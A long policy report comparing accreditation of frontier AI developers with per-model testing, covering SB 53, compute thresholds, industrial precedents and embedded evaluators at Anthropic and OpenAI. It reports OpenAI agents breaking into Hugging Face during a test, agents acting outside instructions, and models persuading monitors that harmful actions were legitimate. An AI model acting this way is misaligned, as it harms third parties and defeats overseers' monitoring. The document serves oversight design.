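The security of model weights is the best understood area. In 2024, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, described five levels of security, ranging from stopping amateurs to withstanding the most capable governments' highest-priority operations. A team could judge fairly well which level a developer meets. The level a model needs depends on how dangerous it is, so the team would also need to examine the developer's risk evaluations.

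Tests of a model's dangerous capabilities can be unreliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure. If a model fails to design a dangerous virus, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have prompted it poorly. The testers can try again with more effort, but they cannot rule out that someone more skilled would get the model to do it.

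Developers' internal use of their own models is the least visible subject on the list. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from this use, normally every three months. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. This protects secrets, but it also prevents outside researchers from comparing developers to work out what good practice is. An accreditor that visited all the developers could make that comparison.

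A written procedure for stopping a release is weak evidence that a developer would stop one. An accreditation team would learn more by asking when someone last used the procedure, what the objection was, and whether the person who objected still has the same job. If nobody has ever delayed a release, either the developer's models have been very safe or the procedure doesn't work.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why the definition of an incident matters. The Iowa Attorney General (2026) joined other states in a letter to OpenAI about the break-in, which lasted several days and involved more than 17,000 actions by OpenAI's agent. The letter cites a Reuters report in which sources said OpenAI did not notice for a week. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.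 But most of the incidents it defines involve death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Because the break-in happened during a test, lawyers could argue either way about whether it qualified. The 15 days also start only when the developer discovers the incident, so poor monitoring delays the deadline. An accreditor could set a broader definition and check how quickly the developer detects and reports incidents.

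Where nobody knows what "good" is, the team can require the developer to explain in writing, with evidence, why its model and safeguards are safe enough. Engineers call this a safety case. Reviewers can look for gaps in the argument even without a number to compare it with. Two teams may reach different conclusions, as hospital inspectors did, but both would be judging whether the model and safeguards are safe enough rather than whether the developer followed its own rules.

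### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers will often depend on staff to point out problems, so they need to know whether staff can do so safely. In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. By 2 October there were reports that the case might involve material shared with an outside AI safety organization, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026).

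OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few public details.

The researchers dispute this, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told he had been fired for how he did it. Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had made colleagues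 less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher may break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigator, and the rule may be too strict for the work the researcher was hired to do. Public statements can't settle this, so an accreditor would need to see the policy, the messages and OpenAI's investigation, and find out how the company treated other employees who shared similar material for commercial reasons.

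Existing standards would help only a little. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 recommends anonymous or confidential reporting and protection from reprisals, but organizations don't have to follow it. SB 53 is stronger because it requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and bars retaliation against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. That protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to outside evaluators such as METR.

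Employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less than the evaluator needs. Before a review begins, the accreditor should therefore agree in writing with the developer on what staff may disclose. The accreditor should choose whom to interview itself, and treat punishment for a permitted disclosure as a serious violation. It should also speak to people who have recently left the developer, since they have less to lose and may be the only ones who know why an objection failed.

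## Judging the developer or judging the model

Security, the internal use of models and the treatment of staff who object are company-wide matters. Yet many AI laws and bills apply once a developer trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power, and some proposals would have outsiders test each model before release.

Lawmakers have to decide whom a law covers and what reviewers examine, and they can base one decision on the model and the other on the developer. California's SB 53, for example, covers a company because of a model it has trained, but most of the law's duties concern how the company manages risk.

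### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a law on frontier AI should start from the company. They compare this entity-based approach with rules for models and rules for uses. Dean Ball, who also proposed the private oversight bodies that would bring legal protection, now works at OpenAI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

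Ball and Ramakrishnan think rules on how AI is used would burden far too many people. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required risk plans and impact assessments from businesses whose AI systems influenced decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. They point out that a small firm advertising a job on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. Such rules also come too late for some dangers, because users can do little about a model that, for example, learned during training to deceive people.

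Rules for models address the source of the danger more directly, but some risks have nothing to do with any model's properties. Even a perfect test of a developer's latest model would not reveal that a foreign government had stolen a training method and used it to build its own models, that the developer had unknowingly hired a saboteur, or that it had quietly abolished the committee meant to stop risky releases.

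Other risks come from combining models. Suppose a developer has a very capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker one that does. Each might pass a test by itself, but someone inside the company could use them together. Likewise, hundreds of small models working in parallel may be able to do what one large model can, although no single one would attract a regulator's attention.

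A company-level rule also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain their models, combine them and connect them to new tools. Under a model-level rule, someone would have to decide how large a change makes a new model, because counting every small change would create constant paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have developers report regularly on major new abilities or dangerous tendencies in any of their models, and report big decisions between those regular reports. A single review of a company's security would also cover every model it stores.

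The main comparison is with banks. Regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure in its procedures can make a safe account risky overnight. With drugs, regulators can concentrate on the product, since a pill that has left the factory does not normally become more dangerous because of something the manufacturer does later.

Many of these examples are hypothetical, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test inside the company. No check at the point of release could have prevented this. Measuring how fast AI improves AI also requires examining the developer. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of a developer's research AI performs, how well people oversee the developer's AI agents, and how the developer divides its computing power.

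Outsiders have begun to examine developers' internal work, with limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. A review of a whole company will usually involve more confidential information than a test of a product already on sale, so the public has to take more of it on trust.

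### Training compute as a trigger

SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which includes any later fine-tuning, also determines which models count as "frontier models". Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at that point. Lawmakers chose the threshold because compute was a rough guide to ability and a developer can estimate it before training.

The threshold was already an unreliable guide in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill that used it. That month OpenAI released the first models in its o1 series, which reason at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the small version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold, although it beat many leading models at mathematics and programming. Part of its strength came from computing power used after training, while it worked on an answer, which the threshold doesn't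 count.

Compute is also hard to count. Developers use one model to write practice material for another, and lawmakers have to decide whether the compute used to write it counts towards the second model's total. They must also decide how to count training runs that fail and restart, and how to treat models that keep learning after release. Two states could set the same threshold and still disagree about whether it covered a particular model.

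In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the strongest evidence yet against the threshold. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some of the most capable models in the world at the time. The count includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. One commenter there noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold.

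If Anthropic trained a highly capable Claude model with less compute than SB 53's threshold, the law would still cover the company, but the model wouldn't be a "frontier model", and Anthropic's safety framework wouldn't legally have to apply to it. A developer that trained all its models efficiently enough to stay below the threshold could avoid the law altogether.

This gap may already have mattered. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blamed the law's reliance on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the break-in it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen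 SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the figure the European Union already uses. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. The lower threshold would help for a while. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and better methods cut the requirement to a third each year. After *t* years it takes 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ operations, which reaches 10²⁵ when 3ᵗ = 10:

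*t* = log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

So after about two years, developers could produce the same ability without crossing the new threshold. The rate of improvement here is an assumption, but any steady rate gives the same kind of result. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but each cut would also cover more models that pose no threat.

Kaplan also discusses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested that developers agree on limits to loss and cross each one only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Better methods reduce loss even when compute stays the same, so a limit on loss would capture some progress that a compute threshold misses. But pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise solving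 problems and writing code. That stage was central to o1, so a limit on loss alone would still miss some progress. Kaplan values loss as a research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Lawmakers could also regulate any model with a clearly dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. That would be especially harmful now, while the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models.

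### Revenue and spending as triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as an illustration, covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A proposed California ballot measure similarly defined "frontier AI companies" by their scale and their research in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026).

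Suppose one company spends $4 billion a year on AI research and used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train its best model. A start-up spends $300 million a year and used 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations to train a mediocre model. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations covers the start-up and misses the larger company. The spending rule does the opposite, which regulators would probably prefer.

SB 53 already considers a company's revenue, but revenue is a poor measure of research. Safe Superintelligence, co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a company sooner, but only after it had spent the money.

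California will soon have to compare these options. Its technology department must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update SB 53's definitions, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The law favours simple definitions that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Compute is hard for outsiders to verify because developers keep the figures secret, and before Anthropic disclosed its training compute, most outside estimates of it had been too high. Spending is easier to audit, but private companies don't have to publish their accounts, and a large company such as Google would have to separate its spending on general AI research from its other spending.

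The department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer, but legislators removed that power, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

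A company might try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and bank regulators have long treated linked companies as one, and that such a split would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. SB 53 already adds up the revenue of affiliated companies.

A spending rule has a more serious weakness when a company cuts back. A developer that stopped its research would fall outside the law within about a year, but its dangerous models would still be on its servers, perhaps with fewer people guarding them. The law should therefore keep covering a company for as long as it holds such models. With that addition, size is a better trigger than compute for the leading developers, but it would not cover a dangerous model from a small developer.

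### The case for testing each model

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for judging models in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes at length. He compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed or used. He wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails.

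Under this plan, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. Two years earlier, Anthropic had expected testing to become a legal requirement eventually but thought it was too soon to settle the standards.

A model test can find a danger that a well-run company has overlooked. Good procedures make mistakes less likely, but an evaluation team can follow every procedure and still fail to think of the right question. A separate team with different habits might think of it. The developer's reputation also influences a test result less than it influences a judgement about the developer's culture.

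Model tests matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download and alter the model, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer cannot monitor it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's comparison with banks works well for a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor it and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, the model is more like the pill that has left the factory, so the last good opportunity to examine it is before publication.

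Small developers are another reason to judge models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities could spread to companies well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate those companies. They would still want closer oversight of the leaders, because new dangers would appear first in their models. That is a good reason to review the leading companies, but it doesn't justify leaving other companies' models untested.

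Amodei's plan keeps the compute threshold and its problems. But under Anthropic's proposal from the same month, an independent evaluator would review the developer's judgement as well as its models. Covered developers would give the evaluator their full risk reports and access to their most capable models, and the evaluator would publish its view of whether each developer had judged the risks correctly.

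### PIP's certified factory

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made breast implants used in dozens of countries. To sell them in the European Union, it needed a certificate from an approved private body, so it hired TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. TÜV Rheinland reviewed PIP's quality system and its design file, which specified a medical silicone gel.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. It did not test finished implants or examine PIP's business records, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. For much of that time, PIP filled implants with a cheaper industrial silicone, and its staff hid the evidence before each visit. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women had received PIP implants. A British expert group later found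 the implants were at least twice as likely to rupture as other brands, but found no evidence the gel was toxic.

Someone could have found the wrong gel by cutting open an implant from a clinic, or by comparing the company's purchases of medical silicone with its sales. The Court of Justice ruled that certifiers did not have to do either, or visit without warning, unless they had reason to suspect a problem. A French appeal court nevertheless found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. European rules now require unannounced audits of such manufacturers at least once every five years, and the auditors must test samples of the product.

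PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, so the case is weak evidence about reviews of honest companies. But it does show what a management-system audit can miss when nobody checks the product. Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate comes from the same kind of audit. If a developer passed an audit of its testing procedure, that would not prove that its latest model had gone through the procedure.

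A product test has to use the product that customers get. In April 2025 Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 model to LMArena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. That version did well, but Meta released a different one to the public. Meta had labelled its entry as experimental, and the ranking measured popularity rather than safety, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test. Testers should therefore take their own sample, for instance by using an ordinary account on the public service after release and comparing its answers with those of the model they tested.

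### Boeing's own inspectors

The FAA approves every new aircraft design, and Amodei would like a regulator to do the same for AI models. The FAA has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so it lets approved organizations inside manufacturers make many of the checks for it. At Boeing, about 1,500 employees belonged to this organization, and the FAA office that supervised them had fewer than 50 staff.

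Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The first version acted only in rare high-speed manoeuvres. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail about four times as far, and made it depend on a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not learn of the change, and the agency approved the aircraft in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

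An international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's checks independently. In a 2016 company survey of employees who did the FAA's work inside Boeing, 39% of those who answered saw signs of undue pressure, according to a House committee's report on the crashes. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and agreed to pay $2.5 billion.

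The FAA had formally judged the aircraft, but much of its judgement rested on trust in Boeing, which had an excellent reputation and knew the aircraft far better than the FAA did. AI developers likewise know their models far better than any government does, so a regulator short of experts would be tempted to accept the developer's own tests. Amodei's third-party testers would not face the pressure that Boeing's employees did, but the developer would still have to tell them what had changed since the test.

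Congress responded in December 2020 by requiring manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and by giving the FAA a say in which of their employees do its work. Congress kept delegation because ending it would have required the FAA to hire a very large number of engineers. An AI regulator could likewise let a developer's staff run routine tests. For the four dangers in Amodei's plan, though, someone outside the company should repeat the tests on the final version of the model.

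### Approved drugs and inspected factories

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews both drugs and the factories that make them. It can refuse to approve a new drug if the factory that will make it has poor controls. The two judgements also have separate legal effects, so if a factory breaks manufacturing rules, the law treats its drugs as adulterated even if nobody finds a fault in the drugs themselves.

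The case of heparin, a blood thinner that doctors had used for decades, shows why the FDA needs both plant inspections and product tests. In late 2007 and early 2008, American patients had severe reactions to the drug, and the FDA received reports of dozens of deaths. The active ingredient came from a plant in Changzhou, China, which the agency had approved as a supplier without an inspection because staff confused it with another plant with a similar name. The ingredient was contaminated with a cheap substance so similar to heparin that the standard tests did not detect it. When inspectors finally visited the plant, they found that it had poor control over its suppliers.

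In the PIP case, auditors of the company missed a faulty product, while in the heparin case, tests of the product missed contamination that began in the supply chain. An earlier inspection of the heparin plant might not have caught the contamination, but it would have given the FDA a chance to notice that the plant could not verify its raw material.

Findings from one review can also prompt the other. Inspectors can visit a factory because its product had bad results, and after a bad inspection they can check the products it has already shipped. An AI regulator could do the same. If outside testers found a dangerous ability that a developer's evaluation team had missed, the accreditor would have good reason to re-examine the team and the other models it had passed.

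The comparison with medicines is imperfect because a drug stays the same after approval. A developer can change a model every week, as Carpenter and Ezell's objection to an FDA for AI implies. Oversight of AI would therefore have to rely more on reviewing the company than oversight of medicines does.

### What each kind of review would catch

The table assumes competent reviewers with good access.

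| Risk | Review of the developer | Test of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or training methods | Yes, through security checks and trial break-ins | No |
| Dangerous ability in a model about to be released | Only indirectly, by checking the developer's tests | Yes, if the testers know what to look for |
| Misuse of a model with published weights | Partly, by checking how the developer decides to publish | Yes, but only before publication |
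| Harm from unreleased models inside the company | Yes | Only if testing starts before internal use |
| AI that speeds up the development of more dangerous AI | Yes, from records of research and computing power | Partly, by testing the model's research skills |
| Several models that are dangerous together | Partly, if reviewers study how the company combines them | Rarely, unless testers get the whole system |
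| Changes after approval | Yes, if reviewers check how the company handles changes | No, until the next test |
| A false account of what the developer sells | Sometimes, from internal records and interviews | Yes, if testers choose their own sample |
| A dangerous model from a small developer | No, if the company is below the size threshold | Yes, if the rule covers the model |

Reviewing the developer covers more of the listed risks and is the only approach that addresses theft. But testing the model is better at identifying dangerous abilities just before public release, and many of the most serious harms could begin with those abilities.

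### A combined system

A combined system could cover any company that meets at least one of several conditions, such as spending more than a set amount on general AI research, training a model above a compute threshold, or publishing a model that performs about as well as the leaders' on tests of dangerous abilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law can mix such triggers. A developer that escaped one would often meet another. The spending condition would also weaken the incentive not to look for dangerous abilities, because the leading developers would be covered whatever they found.

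The accreditor would review each large developer as a whole, and its findings on security and internal use would apply to all of that developer's models. Outside testers would then examine any substantially more capable model for Amodei's four dangers before release. A good company review could shorten these tests, since the testers would not have to reassess the company's security each time, but it would never replace them. The testers should be a different team from the one that reviewed the company, because people who have just praised a developer may be reluctant to fail its next model.

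A failed test would stop one model, while a serious failure in the company review could pause all the developer's new releases.

The extra tests would not cost much. If six developers each released four such models a year, testers would have to examine 24. Brundage and colleagues estimate that their lowest level of assurance costs $300,000 to $600,000, so the total would be roughly $7 million to $14 million a year. The shortage of qualified testers would be a bigger problem than the cost.

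California may be moving in this direction. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, and for independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law, and standards for every AI company would cover many that are far from the frontier. A small company could not handle the full review that OpenAI could, so it would make more sense to test a small developer's model only when its dangerous abilities come close to those of the leading models.

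Foreign developers would be harder to reach. A government can require a model to pass a test before it is sold to the country's citizens or agencies, and can tell domestic cloud companies not to host a model that fails. But it cannot inspect an office in another country without that country's consent, or recall weights that people have already downloaded. If efficient training methods keep spreading, more of the dangerous models will come from companies that a national accreditor cannot visit.

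## How often to review a developer that changes quickly

An accreditor that visits a frontier AI developer in January may have an outdated picture of it by the summer. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 and rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. By 15 July it had newer models, whose risks it assessed in an August report. By late September it had also slowed part of its training to improve safety, as Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). A reviewer would want to know about all of these changes, which came in under nine months.

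### How quickly a review goes out of date

Suppose important changes arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance that none has arrived *t* years after a review is e^(−rt). Averaging that chance over a review cycle of *T* years gives the share of time in which nothing has changed since the last review:

(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ e^(−rt) dt = (1 − e^(−rT)) / (rT)

With four changes a year and a yearly review, rT is 4 and the share is (1 − 0.018) / 4, so the latest review still describes the company about 25% of the time. The table compares this with something that changes once every two years on average, as a company's security organization or senior management might.

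| Time between reviews | Share of time with no change, at four changes a year | Share of time with no change, at one change every two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years, as for some universities | 2.5% | 20% |
| 3 years, as for hospitals | 8% | 52% |
| 1 year | 25% | 79% |
| 6 months | 43% | 88% |
| 1 month | 85% | 98% |

If a developer changes four times a year, an accreditor would need to repeat its review about every 20 days to keep it up to date 90% of the time. A full review takes longer than that. Reviewing every six months, the period used in a bill called the FRONTIER Act, leaves the review out of date more than half the time.

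The formula also leaves out the delay between a review and its publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November and covered the models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. At four important changes a year, the chance that nothing important had changed in that time is e^(−4 × 113/365), or 29%. If every six-monthly review took as long to appear, the published findings would be up to date only about 13% of the time, instead of 43% with no delay.

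That delay was not unusual. METR (2026) published its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report in May. It then published an updated version because Anthropic was revising the report.

The assumption that changes arrive independently is doubtful too. Developers often change several things at once, as Anthropic did in February, which makes the periods between changes longer than the formula implies. But a developer that knows the date of its next review could delay an awkward change until the week after. The formula also assumes that any change makes the whole review obsolete, but the accreditor may learn nothing new from a new model about how the company treats staff who object.

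An accreditor therefore doesn't need to review everything at the same interval. It could examine security and management once a year and still have a fairly current picture of them, but models, safeguards and safety frameworks change too quickly to be reviewed on a fixed schedule.

### Reviews that follow an event

American college accreditors have a partial solution. Between full reviews, a college must get approval for a "substantive change", such as a new owner or its first doctoral programme. An accreditor of AI developers could likewise start a review when a developer trains a much more capable model, weakens its framework, suffers a theft or dismisses several safety staff. Each review would cover only what had changed, so it could be much shorter than a full one.

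METR's six-day investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face was a review of this kind, although it required OpenAI's consent. Under a compulsory system, someone would have to decide which events were serious enough to require a review. A developer making that decision can call an incident minor, while a legal definition may miss events that matter, as SB 53's apparently missed that break-in.

A very broad definition would instead trigger too many investigations. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that cases of AI agents acting outside their instructions came to light every week or two from late August to mid-October 2026. If each case had led to a six-day investigation, a single team would have had time for little else.

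Gradual change is harder to catch. Suppose an accreditor reviews any update that raises a model's score on a test of hacking skill by ten points. A developer could release five updates that each add four points, and the accreditor would review none of them. The accreditor should instead measure the total change since its last review, which would trigger a new review after the third update.

### Continuous monitoring

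An accreditor could also receive data continuously, as INPO does from nuclear plants. A developer might send its incident log, records of computing power and alerts from the software that monitors its AI agents. The accreditor would then notice many changes within days, without waiting for the developer to report an event.

But the data are useful only if they measure the right thing. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged whether its models could evade its internal monitoring partly from a test of how well they could conceal their actions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered the test a poor proxy for the ability to evade monitoring. One tactic it missed was persuading the monitor that a harmful action was legitimate, which models have since done in real incidents, according to 春夏冬 (2026),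 in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. An accreditor would have had the same blind spot however often it received the test scores.

Someone also has to ask why a number has changed. A fall in alerts may mean that the agents are behaving better, that they have learned to avoid detection, or that an engineer has raised the alert threshold. A reviewer inside the company can ask the engineer in person.

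Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such reviewers. Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, says that outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release, too late to catch dangers from its use inside the company. A resident team could watch a model's training and everyday use over several months, and would see changes that nobody thought to report.

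METR has tried an approach between a visit and a permanent presence. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models at the time. Over a one-month window, METR assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies used internally. Using the same window for every company makes them easier to compare and prevents a developer from escaping review by postponing a release. But METR published the results in May, two months after the window closed.

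### Resident bank examiners

Bank supervision is the main precedent for resident reviewers. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises American national banks, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones all year. They read internal reports, question managers and check whether the bank has fixed earlier problems. Each bank pays for this through compulsory fees and cannot send the examiners away. If it ignores their findings, the OCC can issue a binding order or impose a fine.

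There is fairly good evidence that closer supervision makes banks safer. In 1983 a regional supervisor of American savings and loan associations, which mostly made home loans, moved its office from Arkansas to Texas. Many of its staff didn't follow, and for a while it examined lenders less often. The economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in 2021 that lenders in its region took more risks as a result, and that more of them failed. The move had nothing to do with the lenders' condition, so it comes close to an experiment on how often to examine them.

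A 2020 study by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser also relied on an accident of geography. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention from supervisors than banks of similar size in districts that have larger ones. Their loans were less risky, and they were no less profitable. Neither study tested resident examiners separately from other kinds of supervision, so the two are better evidence for frequent contact than for keeping examiners on site permanently.

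Resident examiners have also missed or tolerated serious misconduct. Wells Fargo employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The OCC admitted in a 2017 review that its examiners had known by early 2010 of 700 employee complaints about cheating on those targets, but had not made the bank find out why there were so many. The examiners did too little with the kind of information that residents are supposed to find. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the sales pressure in 2013, and regulators did not fine the bank over the accounts until 2016.

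Some examiners also become too deferential to the bank. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had not been tougher. Beim reported in 2009 that they deferred too much to the banks, and one person he interviewed told him they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The New York Fed later hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, to examine Goldman Sachs from the inside, and fired her in 2012 after about seven months. Segarra said she was fired because she would not soften a finding about Goldman's policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding whose account was true.

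Supervisors have rules against this drift. The OCC moves the head of each large-bank team to another post after about five years, and federal law bars senior examiners from working for a bank for a year after they leave its team. These rules address job offers and long friendships, but three weeks is too short for either to develop. New examiners probably defer to the bank because they depend on its staff to explain how it works.

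### METR inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some evidence about its safety work is commercially sensitive or could help criminals, so it would let outsiders examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, desks in its offices and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on the same risks. The company withholds customers' data, legally privileged documents and information about its models' architecture. Anthropic's reason for withholding the architecture, according to 春夏冬, is that METR also works with competitors and the architecture seldom matters for assessing risk. Staff can share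 architectural information when it does matter, but only with explicit approval. The team is walled off from the rest of METR.

METR can publish its analysis of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto it. The company can require METR to remove information in categories that Anthropic defined in advance, and it decides what belongs in them. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

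These terms are much better than the earlier ones. When Jurkovic and colleagues wrote their review, Anthropic could have blocked it or removed any part, though it did neither. METR had far more access for its October assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted the report heavily. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some of the removals were hard to describe without revealing the information that had been removed.

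Anthropic does not pay METR for this work, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, to provide other embedded evaluators, but thinks pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators.

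It is not publicly clear who can end METR's stay, or how much notice they must give. A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Nothing in the published terms resolves this objection. Expelling METR would hurt Anthropic, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn and had told investors at length about its safety measures. But METR, unlike a bank examiner, has to rely on investors and journalists continuing to care.

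### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organizations, each with a narrower task.

According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, whether models try to do so, and whether anyone would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research organization, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception.

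Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the work to a contractor's. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but an accreditor couldn't rely on it as an independent review.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
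|---|---|---|---|
| Access | About the same as the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of print | Information in set categories, which the company interprets | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |
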